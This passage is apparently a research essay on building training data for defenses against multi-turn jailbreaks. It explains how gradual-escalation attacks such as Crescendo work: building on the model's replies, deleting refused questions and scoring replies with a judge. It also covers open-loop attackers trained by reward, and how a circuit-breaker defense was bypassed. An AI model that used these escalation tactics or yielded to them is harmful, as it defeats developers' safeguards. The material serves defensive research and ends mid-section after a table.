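# Generating training data for defenses against multi-turn attacks that depend on model replies

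## Background: multi-turn attacks, defenses and the data they learn from

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a chat model past its safeguards, so that it produces something its developer has tried to prevent. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by FAR.AI, an organization that tests the security of AI systems, these safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its reasoning before it answers. Some jailbreaks need only a single message, while others take a conversation in which the attacker writes each new message after reading the model's last reply.

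Conversational attacks are hard to train a defense against because defenses learn from examples, and these attacks have no fixed text to collect. The attacker's wording depends on the target model's replies, so the user turns in a saved conversation are reactions to one model. A different model, or the same model after more training, would have replied differently, and a competent attacker would have written different messages in response.

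### Turns and the conversation history

A turn is one message from the user and the model's reply. The conversation history is everything both sides have written so far, in order. It usually begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from whoever runs the service. The user does not normally see this prompt.

A chat model has no memory of the conversation apart from that history. (Products that "remember" earlier chats generally do it by pasting notes about them into the same text.) As a language model, it takes in a text, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. When the user sends a third message, the software gives the model one document containing the system prompt, both earlier exchanges and the new message, with markers to show who wrote what, and the model continues it. The model's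 weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stay the same between turns.

Write s for the system prompt, u for the user's messages and r for the replies. The third reply is then a sample from

P(r₃ | s, u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, u₃)

The model conditions each reply on its own earlier replies as well as the user's messages, so a concession in its first reply becomes part of the input for its third.

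*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, describes multi-turn attacks as ones that spread intent across a conversation and allow later prompts to depend on earlier responses. Some of these attacks are open-loop, meaning the attacker fixes every message before the target answers. In a closed-loop attack, such as the gradual-escalation method Crescendo, the attacker chooses each message after reading the target's earlier replies.

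### A running example: the ending of a novel

Suppose a publisher runs an assistant for readers of a new detective novel. The system prompt's only rule is not to reveal the ending, in which the culprit is the narrator's sister. If a user asks directly who the culprit is, the assistant politely refuses to say.

The user first asks about the book's themes. The assistant says the book is about loyalty in a family and what people will overlook for its sake, which the rule allows. The user asks which characters carry that theme. The assistant names the narrator and the sister, and adds that the sister has more to hide than she lets on. In the third message, the user asks how the last chapter resolves what the assistant just said about the sister. After two turns of helpfully discussing the book, the assistant may well answer.

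The user does not ask for the culprit in any of the three messages. The third message makes no sense without the assistant's second reply, and if the assistant had named the narrator's employer instead of the sister, the user would have asked about the employer. Many innocent readers also ask about themes and characters, so a defense that refused to answer the first question would be no use to them.

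Spreading a request over several turns raises the odds of success. In Cisco's tests, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.19% with a single turn to 11.16% with several, and against GPT-5.4 from 2.74% to 24.68%. Both models are now old, but Cisco tested the same models both ways, which few other comparisons do. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), researchers pointed out that the field mostly evaluated defenses against single-message attacks. They commissioned expert red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), who got past existing defenses by talking to the models over several turns.

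### The attacker, the target, the judge and the defense

Producing defensive data involves four roles. The attacker writes the user's side of the conversation and may be a person or a language model, called an attacker model. The target model is the chat model under attack. The judge, a model or a classifier, scores whether a reply achieves the attacker's goal. The defense is whatever learns from the results. A rollout is one complete conversation between an attacker and a target.

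Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports test results and was published with the two models in September, describes a test that uses the first three roles. In-house policy experts specify a synthetic user's persona, objectives and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes that user's messages, and the model under test replies. Whether the model behaved appropriately throughout the conversation is judged against a rubric specific to the risk area. For one test suite, Anthropic wrote sixteen scenarios and generated ten conversations from each. Anthropic describes this as a test, but the same procedure produces training data if someone keeps the conversations.

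The judge deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. A crude judge for the novel could search each reply for the sister's name next to the word "culprit", but it would miss every paraphrase. A stricter one would have to decide whether "look closely at the family" already reveals too much. In the suite with sixteen scenarios, Anthropic counts partial help toward a harmful outcome as harmful, even if the reply doesn't complete the request. A more lenient rule would have produced a better score from the same conversations. Success is easier to verify for some goals. In an internal test of its cyber safeguards, Anthropic gives an attacker model up to 400 calls to the target, lets it return to an earlier point in the conversation after a failure, and automatically checks whether it reached a concrete goal.

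### Where a defense can sit

A developer can train a defense into the target model's weights or use a separate monitor that reads the conversation and decides whether to let it continue. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from an AI governance research institute, classifies these as model-level and deployment-level interventions, respectively. It also covers filtering initial training data, restricting access, and testing before release. Developers commonly use both trained-in defenses and monitors. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combines trained-in refusals with system-level safety classifiers and offline abuse detection.

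The two defenses need different training examples, even when both come from the same attack. To train the target itself, a developer takes the novel conversation up to and including the question about the last chapter, and pairs it with the reply the assistant ought to have given. That reply might decline to discuss the last chapter, mention spoilers, and offer to go on about the sister as she appears in the first half of the book. Training then makes this reply more probable after that history. In the usual method, supervised fine-tuning, it does so by minimizing

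−Σ log P(yᵢ | history, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where the yᵢ are the tokens of the desired reply. The history supplies context and usually has no term of its own in the sum, so the model does not practice writing the user's questions or its own two earlier replies.

A monitor's training example pairs a conversation with a label. The novel conversation up to the question about the last chapter gets the label "stop". The same conversation, cut off after the second reply, gets "continue". If q is the monitor's estimate of the probability that the right label is "stop", and z is 1 for "stop" and 0 for "continue", training minimizes

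−[z log q + (1 − z) log(1 − q)]

This doesn't require anyone to write a good reply, but someone has to decide at which turn the conversation went wrong, which can be harder. Monitoring is also harder than judging, though both involve reading the same text. A judge can use the attacker's goal and the outcome of the conversation, while a monitor has to act partway through without being told the user's goal.

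Both defenses need benign look-alikes, which are harmless conversations that resemble an attack in topic and wording. In this example, the user would discuss the same themes and characters, then ask for other novels about family loyalty. The correct reply is a full answer, and the conversation should be labeled "continue". Without such examples, either defense could learn to treat any discussion of the sister as an attack.

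A defense trained into a model is copied along with its weights, though further training can weaken or remove it. A monitor protects only the service that runs it. This difference matters for open-weight models because anyone can download them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the launch article for an index of model safety, describes testing these models locally without safety classifiers because a motivated attacker could run them that way.

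A defense that reads only the current conversation will miss anything outside it. Anthropic reports that the contractor Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours testing the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1 and never got a working result from that model alone. The testers came closest by splitting tasks into requests that the policy allows individually, in one case across new conversations, and by having a weaker second model supply the critical steps.

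### Counting successes and false refusals

The attack success rate is the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that result in a forbidden reply. The rate differs greatly depending on which is counted.

Suppose testers have ten novels, each with an ending to protect, and run the attacker ten times against each. That makes 100 conversations, and the judge finds a leaked ending in 13 of them. Success per try is 13%. The share of endings that leaked at least once in ten tries could be almost anything. If the leaks are spread widely, all ten endings are out, which is 100%. If one novel leaked on every try and another leaked three times, the figure is 20%. And if every try at every novel had the same independent 13% chance, the expected share would be

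1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 75%

Measured results show the same gap. In *CoFiBreak* (2026), an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 13.2% of single tries, and at least once in ten tries for 52.8% of the goals in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The formula predicts about 76% for ten tries. The measured rate was probably lower because the attack succeeded repeatedly on some goals and failed all ten times on others. Researchers therefore have to measure the ten-try rate, since they can't reliably calculate it from the single-try rate.

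A public contest adds another denominator, the number of user messages. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, keeps a public record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It lists a contest held in November 2026 in which 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts broke a model. Each user message counted as an attempt, so an attacker who needed six messages for one break scored one in six. Counted by person, 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or about 26%, got at least one break. *EvalSafetyGap* declines to compare published multi-turn success rates directly, because the studies differ in their harmful requests, turn limits, target versions, judges and stopping rules. That seems the right policy for most of the numbers in this field.

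An attack success rate also means little without the false refusal rate, the share of harmless conversations that a defense blocks. If a defense blocks 6 of 200 harmless conversations about novels, its false refusal rate is 3%. A defense that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of 0% but a false refusal rate of 100%. Artificial Analysis therefore combines refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones in a single score.

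False positives accumulate when a monitor checks a conversation after every turn. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and these errors are independent, it will block about 18% of harmless twenty-turn conversations.

Developers make this trade-off deliberately. Anthropic's classifiers have a "safety margin", a range of requests that they block even though some are harmless, and Anthropic made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. The increase in refusals of benign requests can be small. For Fable 5.1, the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer site raised the share of harmless responses to harmful single-turn requests from 94.67% to 99.53%, while refusals of benign requests rose from 0% to 0.34%.

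### How vulnerable current models are

The strongest public models now withstand most individual attempts, but weaker ones do not. In November 2026 Gray Swan tested a mix of single-turn and multi-turn attacks and put the chance of a break within one attempt at 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological weapons on GPT-6.2 Astra, and at 5.7% and 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon. Purely multi-turn results look worse. On the API without a system prompt, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1, since replaced by Fable 5.2, behaved appropriately throughout 84% of multi-turn child safety conversations, compared with a 99.90% harmless rate on single requests in the same area. With the consumer site's system prompt, the multi-turn figure was 100%. Anthropic's reviewers also noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, which is what multi-turn attackers try to make it do. OpenAI describes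 GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer trajectories. Results vary widely between developers. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported in July that Cisco's researchers had bypassed the filters of major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. In the same month FAR.AI, in a test that was not specifically multi-turn, got past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held.

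Resistance to jailbreaks on weapons requests does not carry over to other subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated FAR.AI talk, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful categories. A rule about the ending of a novel would presumably take closer to ten minutes to break.

Successful attacks on robust targets also take more rollouts to collect. Collecting 100 successful attack conversations takes about 770 rollouts at a success rate of 13% per try, and more than 7,000 at 1.4%.

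## How gradual escalation uses the model's replies

In the conversation about the novel, the user's third message makes sense only because of the assistant's second reply. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) turned this kind of dependence into an attack method called Crescendo. The attacker opens with an innocuous question related to the goal, then moves closer in small steps that build on what the model has just written. The researchers first did this by hand. With at most four attempts per task, they succeeded on nearly every task against the ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and LLaMA models of the time.

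### The attacker's loop

They then automated the attack, using GPT-4 as the attacker model. A run lasts up to ten rounds, and each round goes like this:

1. The attacker model writes a question. Its input includes the goal, examples of successful attacks, its own earlier questions, summaries of the target's replies and the scores those replies got.
2. The target answers.
3. A refusal judge checks the answer. If the target refused, or a content filter stepped in, the software deletes the question from the target's conversation and the attacker model writes another. It can do this up to ten times.
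4. If the target answered, another judge estimates from 0 to 100 how fully the answer achieves the goal, and the attacker model gets that score before it writes again.

GPT-4 also served as the judge. Its output sometimes stated that a reply had completed the task but still labeled the reply a failure, on the grounds that success would break GPT-4's safety rules. The researchers added another GPT-4 check to catch these cases.

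The attacker's side of the loop can be written as a policy, meaning a rule that turns a situation into an action:

qₜ = A(g, Hₜ₋₁)

Here qₜ is the attacker's message at turn t, g is the goal, and Hₜ₋₁ is the history through turn t−1, including the scores. When the attacker is a language model, A is random, so the same goal and history can produce different messages.

In the conversation about the novel, the history is empty when the attacker asks about the book's themes, so A has only the goal to work with. The judge gives the assistant's answer about family loyalty a 0. The attacker builds on that answer by asking about the characters. The assistant hints that the sister is hiding something, which narrows the possibilities, so the judge gives this reply a 20.

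The attacker tries a shortcut by asking directly whether the sister did it, and the assistant refuses. The software deletes this exchange from the assistant's copy of the conversation, which again ends with the assistant's remark about the sister. The attacker's copy records that the direct question failed. The attacker then asks about the last chapter instead, and the assistant reveals the ending. A transcript saved from the assistant's side would contain three friendly questions and no refusal.

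Leaving deletions aside, the probability of a whole conversation is

∏ₜ A(qₜ | g, Hₜ₋₁) · M(rₜ | Hₜ₋₁, qₜ)

where M is the target model and rₜ its reply. Replacing M with another model therefore changes both sides of the conversation. Russinovich and colleagues saw what this meant for anyone collecting data. Adaptive datasets for testing or training are hard to build, they wrote, because "multiple turns depend on the specific model's response". They proposed running their tool against each model instead.

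### What the earlier turns contribute

To see what each turn adds, the researchers ran an ablation, testing the attack with parts removed. They used LLaMA-2 70b and a mild task, getting the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The full attack asks for a short history of English profanity, then for a short history of the swear word, and finally for a paragraph using "it".

| Messages sent, in order | Success of the last message |
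|---|---|
| History of the word | 36.2% |
| History of profanity, history of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word, paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| History of profanity, history of the word, paragraph using "it" | 99.9% |
| History of profanity, history of the word, paragraph using the word, now named | under 1% |

To get these figures, the researchers inferred success from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure", and failure from the probability that it would begin with "I", since this model tended to open its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They did not count finished paragraphs. The figures also come from one short example on a model that is now very old.

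The last row is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. The user's previous message had already referred to the word, so "it" points back to the user's text as well as the model's. The researchers concluded that relying on the model's own text works better than stating the request outright, but this overlap makes that conclusion less certain.

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the model's text matters. The researchers cut the model's last reply before the final request to its first sentence, then restored the rest one sentence at a time. The probability of "Sure" rose as the text grew, and it still reached 100% when they left out the most influential sentence. The only sentences that didn't raise it contained a reminder of the nature of the task, such as a remark that the word is controversial. A model that repeats its caveats throughout a reply may therefore be harder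 to manipulate through gradual escalation, at least in this example.

All the messages in this experiment were fixed in advance. The results show that the target's compliance depends on the conversation before a request, but they don't show that the attacker had to read that conversation.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for the same effect inside the model. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations from single-turn examples to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones. They applied it to the final replies of five successful Crescendo conversations, varying how much of the earlier conversation they included before each reply. With more history, the classifier labeled fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, and the sharpest drop usually came from adding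 back just one earlier exchange.

They also pasted each conversation into a single user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's own. This made almost no difference to the classifier's results, and the attack generally still worked. Hiding the earlier replies from the model raised the harmful share in some conversations and barely changed it in others, where the attack probably relied mostly on the user's messages. The tests covered only five conversations with two versions of Llama-3-8B, one of them hardened by a defense called circuit breakers. They can't establish how common each pattern is, but they suggest that the replies matter as text in the context, whoever wrote them.

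### Attacks that never read a reply

An open-loop attacker chooses the whole sequence from the goal alone:

(q₁, …, q_T) = A(g)

The user's messages then have the same distribution whatever the target is. An open-loop message can still refer to a reply that the attacker hasn't seen. Someone attacking the novel assistant could decide beforehand to ask which two characters matter most, and then what happens to the second one in the last chapter. The second question works equally well if the assistant names the employer second.

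Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendo with an attack of this type, the Contextual Interaction Attack, using GPT-4 as the attacker model for both. The Contextual Interaction Attack succeeded on 35.6% of tries against GPT-4 and 42.4% against Gemini Pro, while Crescendo succeeded on 56.2% and 82.6%. Over ten tries, the gap on GPT-4 narrowed, with the Contextual Interaction Attack succeeding on 82% of tasks and Crescendo on 98%. Crescendo could also withdraw refused questions, so its lead doesn't come only from building on the model's answers.

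Open-loop attacks have improved since then. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker model to write its entire list of messages without seeing any reply. With one try per request, it succeeded on 79.9% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, against Qwen2.5-3B, 77.2% against Llama-3.1-8B and 83.3% against GPT-4.1-mini. Its average across the three models was 80.1%, compared with 39.9% for Crescendo.

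That comparison favors SEMA. Crescendo interacted only with GPT-4.1-mini, and the researchers reused the resulting messages on the other two models. SEMA had also trained on 80% of the AdvBench requests. The fairest figures are those for GPT-4.1-mini on HarmBench, which SEMA had not trained on. SEMA still led there, 79.8% to 47.8%.

SEMA did need feedback, but it got it during training. The researchers ran each list of messages against a training-time target, Llama-3.1-8B, and rewarded the attacker according to the last reply:

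R = ½ · Alignment · (Risk + Detail)

All three terms run from 0 to 1. Alignment measures whether the reply answers the original request, Risk how harmful it is, and Detail how specific it is. Because Alignment multiplies the rest, a long, detailed answer on the wrong subject scores close to 0, as would an essay on family loyalty in the novel example that never identified the culprit. By the end of training, the attacker's weights encode a good deal about how a chat model tends to respond, so the attacker can plan for replies without seeing them.

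Feng and colleagues also argue that reading the model's replies can hurt an attack. If the assistant politely steers toward the author's other books, an attacker that builds on each answer may follow, and the conversation ends up pleasant but useless to the attacker. They call this intent drift.

SEMA's advantage was smaller against GPT-oss-20B, the most resistant model tested. On HarmBench, SEMA beat Crescendo by 39.0% to 35.2% under one judge and tied with it at 15.1% under another. Crescendo's messages were apparently written for GPT-4.1-mini here too, so this result is weak evidence about the value of live feedback against a harder target.

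### Swapping the parts of an attack

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, broke five multi-turn attacks into interchangeable parts. One part sets the overall strategy, one writes the messages, one repairs messages that failed, one decides whether to continue, retry or start over, and one judges success. Before comparing the parts, the researchers had to equalize the conditions, and that alone changed the ranking. Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 45.9% against GPT-5 when they limited every attack to ten exchanges with the target, three retries per turn and no restarts. Foot-in-the-Door fell from 86.8% to 17.6% against GPT-4o when three judges had to agree on each success. With both controls in place, the success rates were:

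| Attack | How it writes messages | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | After each reply | 67.3% | 18.3% | 63.5% | 45.9% |
| X-Teaming | After each reply | 59.8% | 25.2% | 59.1% | 39.0% |
| Chain of Attack | In advance, with repairs | 44.7% | 11.3% | 40.3% | 34.6% |
| ActorBreaker | In advance, with repairs | 19.5% | 10.7% | 17.6% | 18.9% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | In advance, with repairs | 17.6% | 7.6% | 28.9% | 22.6% |

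Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two attacks that write each message after reading the last reply, did best against every target. When the researchers started from Crescendo and replaced one part at a time, the message writer made the most difference, and repair and flow control made a moderate one. They say the two attacks' lead "may reflect" better use of the target's responses. The caution is warranted because the message writers also differ in their instructions and examples. The other three attacks also use the target's responses, to revise messages they have already planned.

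A later experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback. The researchers kept Crescendo's message writer, which already read every reply, and added X-Teaming's repair and flow control, which use the judge's scores to decide what to do next. The combination beat both Crescendo and X-Teaming on 19 of 21 models, while plain Crescendo did better on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Compared with plain Crescendo, the combination raised the success rate from 64.8% to 89.9% against Llama 4 Scout and from 25.2% to 38.7% against GPT-5. Making fuller use of the scores therefore helped on most targets.

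### How much depends on reading the replies

In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) removed one exchange at a time from successful attacks, kept the attacker's last message unchanged, and had the target answer it again. The attack failed in 47.1% of cases and still worked in 52.9%, whereas removing turns should weaken an attack steadily if long conversations work mainly by accumulating context. Both percentages are rough because a fresh reply can fail by chance, which makes an unneeded turn look essential, and two turns that do the same job each look unnecessary when only one is removed.

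In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) instead dropped the earliest messages from successful attacks by X-Teaming and by TROJail, a trained attacker. They sent the remaining messages unchanged to the same target in a new conversation, where it wrote new replies. They recorded the smallest share of the messages that still got as far as the original attack. In 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, this share averaged 51%, or between two and three messages.

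Two-turn attacks kept an average of 73% of their turns with X-Teaming and 68% with TROJail. A two-turn attack can only keep 50% or 100%, so the final message alone was enough in about 54% and 64% of cases, respectively. The method takes the shortest sequence that works, so a rerun that succeeds by chance makes an attack look more compressible than it is. Still, these messages were written in response to one set of replies and often worked with another set from the same model. The researchers point out that the dropped turns may have been necessary for finding the later messages.

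Extra context can make an attack less effective. Wei and colleagues gave failed X-Teaming attacks five more turns against six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Returning to the most promising turn with all the earlier history raised the success rate by an average of 10.5 percentage points. Keeping only the messages needed to reach that turn raised it by 17.4 points instead, although finding those messages took extra calls to the target. Allowing more turns doesn't always help either. A small version of SEMA's attacker improved as the researchers raised the turn limit from one to seven, then got worse at ten, possibly because the model was too weak to plan that far. In *SoK*, a systematization of 45 multi-turn attack methods, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) found that success depends more on how deliberately the attacker arranges the turns than on matched increases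 in context length or number of queries.

A short, well-chosen context therefore accounts for much of the attack's success, but it is unclear whether the attacker must see the replies to choose it. None of these studies tested the same attacker with and without access to the replies. The closest evidence is a comparison between two of the studies. He et al. trained an attacker that reads every reply, and it succeeded on 79.7% of HarmBench requests against Llama-3.1-8B, the model it had trained against. SEMA, which had also trained against Llama-3.1-8B but doesn't read replies, reached 70.6% with the same requests and judge. The attackers differ in size and training method, so the nine-point difference can't be attributed entirely to reading the replies. The difference was far larger against GPT-oss-20B, at 82.8% versus 39.0%, but only the attacker that reads replies had trained against that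 model.

I estimate that live feedback accounts for less than half of the success against a weak model that the attacker has already trained on, and for a larger share when the target is unfamiliar or often refuses.

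## Why a fixed set of conversations loses its value

Defensive training makes a target model less familiar to an attacker and more likely to refuse. After a developer trains the model on saved attack conversations, those conversations are therefore a poor guide to how it will reply.

### How small differences compound

The probability of a conversation, as before, is the product of the attacker's term A and the target's term M at every turn. Suppose a developer replaces the old target with a new one while the attacker's policy stays the same. For any saved conversation, the attacker's terms are then identical in both products and cancel:

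P_new / P_old = ∏ₜ M_new(rₜ | Hₜ₋₁, qₜ) / M_old(rₜ | Hₜ₋₁, qₜ)

The ratio depends only on the two targets. Because it is a product, a modest difference in each reply becomes a large difference over a long conversation.

As a made-up example, suppose every reply from the novel assistant draws attention to either the sister or the narrator's employer. The old assistant picks the sister 60% of the time and the new one 40%. A saved conversation with four replies about the sister is then (0.4/0.6)⁴ ≈ 0.2 times as likely with the new assistant. The developer could correct for this by weighting each saved conversation by its ratio, which is called importance weighting. But a few conversations would end up with most of the weight. Dividing the number of saved conversations by their average squared weight gives a standard estimate of how many fresh ones they are worth, which is about 540 for 1,000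 four-turn conversations and 210 for 1,000 ten-turn ones. Weighting also can't add conversations that the old assistant never produced.

The exact wording of a model's reply usually matters less than whether the attacker's next saved message still makes sense after it. Suppose, again for illustration, that each new reply leaves the next saved message sensible with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that all four replies before the fifth message do so is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. For the nine replies before the tenth message, it is about 0.13.

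Data from real chats suggest that an average survival rate of 0.8 per message is not absurd. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that 36.4% of user messages in real multi-turn chats were self-contained. If those messages always survive a change of target, the others need to survive about 69% of the time to reach that average. An attacker who deliberately builds on the model's replies would presumably send fewer self-contained messages, which would lower the average.

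Careful scripting can help fixed messages fit different models' replies. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, sent the same 25 messages to six models to test how they respond to signs of distress. They wrote the messages to get predictable replies. For example, the scripted user asks what to cook with pasta and an egg, then reports not having the last ingredient, which fits almost any recipe. A language model and then the first author checked 750 user turns. They flagged 55, but the author considered none jarring enough to affect the conversation. In one case, the model had declined to help plan a trip, and the user later asked for help with it anyway.

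An attacker can also write this way, and an open-loop attacker like the one Feng and colleagues trained has to. Its saved messages should stay coherent for longer than Crescendo's, though they can be coherent and still fail as attacks.

### Four ways the data go wrong

The target model in the recorded conversations may not be the one that needs defending. A developer with a new model often has only conversations with an older model or someone else's. The ratio above measures this mismatch.

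Even if the conversations were recorded with the right model, training on them changes how that model replies. If the training works, the assistant helping with the novel discusses the characters without hinting that the sister has something to hide, so the saved question about that hint no longer makes sense. The more the training changes the assistant's early replies, the sooner the data go out of date, so some developers repeat the attack after each round of training.

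The attacker also responds to the new refusals. If the trained assistant declines to discuss the last chapter, the same attacker, following the same policy, might ask for a reading-group guide to the whole book. The old data are unlikely to contain that branch, because the old assistant answered the question about the last chapter and the attack ended there. Transcripts saved from the target's side of a Crescendo attack make this gap worse because they leave out the refused questions. A new attacker introduces further branches, as happened when models trained on SafeMTData, a public set of attack conversations, were tested against one.

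Finally, the saved replies come from another model, and the defended model would not have written them. The novel assistant may learn from a saved conversation to refuse after it has hinted at the sister's secret. That is worth learning, but it gives the assistant no practice in withholding the hint. A developer can have the defended model write new replies to the saved messages, but later messages may then not fit those replies.

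It is less clear how much damage the foreign replies do. Huang, Choshen and colleagues found that models rely too heavily on earlier replies, so errors and habits of style carry over into later answers. In one of their examples, a user asks for code using one method and later asks to switch to another. The model carries over a setting that doesn't belong in the new code when its earlier answer is in the context, but it gets the code right when that answer is left out.

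Other studies found smaller effects. *TurnWise* (2026), a comparison of single-turn and multi-turn ability, reports that putting a weaker model's replies in the history changed absolute scores but usually did not change the models' ranking. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes a safety benchmark that keeps the saved replies of the models used to build it. The one multi-turn attack examined in that paper did not succeed notably more often when the replies came from the model under test. Saved replies therefore seem acceptable for ranking models, but they are riskier for measuring how often one model fails.

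### The parallel with imitation learning

Robotics researchers ran into a version of this problem well before chat models existed. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied what happens when the program's own actions determine which situations it faces next. One of their tests was a racing game. A program that has only seen an expert drive down the middle of the track has no examples of steering back from the edge. One small steering error can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it is likely to make another.

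Let T be the number of steps, ε the learner's error rate on the states the expert visits, and J the total cost of a run, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Training on the expert's states guarantees only that

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The square appears because there are T chances to make a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. The bound is tight, meaning that some problems really do get this bad. If ε is instead the error rate on the states that the learner itself visits, the guarantee becomes

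J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where u limits how much one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward. With an error rate of 1%, 20 steps and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 0.2, compared with 4 under the first bound.

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects training data from the states the learner itself reaches. In the first round, the learner trains on the expert's runs. In each later round, the learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for every state the learner reached, and training starts again on all the data collected so far.

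For the new assistant, a state is the conversation so far, an action is a reply, and the expert is whoever writes the reply the assistant should give. Conversations saved from an older model contain the states that the older model reached. Applying DAgger would mean letting the current version of the assistant talk, then correcting its replies in the conversations that result.

The linear bound also depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one error can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The assistant can recover from a hint about the sister by declining to discuss the last chapter, but no later reply can undo naming the culprit.

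Conversations with an attacker differ from driving on a racetrack because the attacker helps choose the states, while the track doesn't change in response to a driver's weaknesses. Ross and colleagues' ε is an average over the states that the learner visits, which doesn't matter to an attacker. If the assistant mishandles 1% of the conversations that ordinary readers start, an attacker who finds one of those can start it again every day.

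DAgger's guarantee allows for an adversary to some extent, because it comes from online learning, where the losses may change adversarially from round to round. But it only brings the learner's average loss close to that of the best single policy in hindsight. If every available policy leaks endings, the learner can meet the guarantee and still leak them. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who appears after training stops. DAgger is a good reason to collect data from the current model, but it doesn't show that enough rounds will make the model safe.

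### A defense that learned from single messages

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how well circuit breakers, a defense trained on single exchanges, protect Llama-3-8B against a multi-turn attack. This defense fine-tunes a model so that its internal activations on harmful exchanges point in a direction unrelated to the original model's, which disrupts the harmful reply as the model writes it. The training also includes harmless exchanges, which teach the model to keep its other activations unchanged.

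The researchers chose ten harmful goals and ran 20 automated Crescendo attacks for each, allowing up to ten turns and ten backtracks (withdrawn messages) per attack. A language model scored the results against written criteria. The attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the model with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% against the original Llama-3-8B. In the paper that introduced circuit breakers, single-turn attacks that the model had not seen in training succeeded an average of 3.8% of the time.

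Results varied widely by goal. The defense cut the attack success rate from 55.6% to 7.1% for one goal, but the rate rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for another. With at most 20 attacks per goal, some of this variation is noise. The scores are also rough. Some of the 20 runs apparently weren't counted, since most of the rates for individual goals are not multiples of 5%, and the researchers found that the scoring model's judgments of success didn't always match their own. The 3.8% comes from different attacks and a different evaluation. Even so, these problems are unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points.

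The model's internal activations suggest a reason for the gap. In the defended model, activations from harmful and harmless single exchanges form two clearly separate clusters, and the researchers' classifier told them apart with 99.9% accuracy on unseen examples. After a full Crescendo conversation, the activations of the final, harmful reply mostly fell among the harmless examples. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the activations of that same reply moved toward the harmful cluster. The defense had learned to react to a region of activations that the gradual conversation mostly did not produce. The researchers caution that the classifier may be detecting some other difference between the two kinds of conversation, rather than harmfulness.

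This is evidence of a gap between single-turn and multi-turn data rather than of staleness, because the defense had no multi-turn recordings to go out of date. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that handle both images and text, where methods trained on static data lost over 40% of their safety between single-turn and multi-turn tests.

The choice of attacker also affects which defense looks stronger. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a defended model called Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than the circuit-breaker model, but human red teamers had more success against Cygnet. A developer who compared the two using only automated attack data would have picked the one that people found easier to break.

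### Replay compared with live conversation

The obvious experiment is to record attacks on a model, retrain that model, then compare replaying the recordings with using a live attacker who pursues the same goals under the same judge. Few published studies make this kind of comparison, and none of those discussed here runs exactly this experiment. Wei and colleagues replayed attack messages and generated new replies, but they used the same model the messages were originally written for.

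The cleanest comparison of replayed and live conversations, *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses ordinary tasks. Its simulated user reads each reply before writing the next message. In one scenario, the owner of a small bakery keeps adding commitments and then asks for a rollout plan. The assistant passes if it notices that the bakery can't handle all the commitments.

On 200 matched cases, models passed 36.5% of the time with the live user and 35.0% with replayed user messages. Going by those averages, replay looks fine. The researchers then picked scenarios where one model had passed live and another had failed, and gave each model the other's saved conversation:

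| What the model received | Failing model now passed | Passing model now failed |
|---|---|---|
| The other model's user messages | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| The other model's whole history, replies included | 62.5% | 60.4% |

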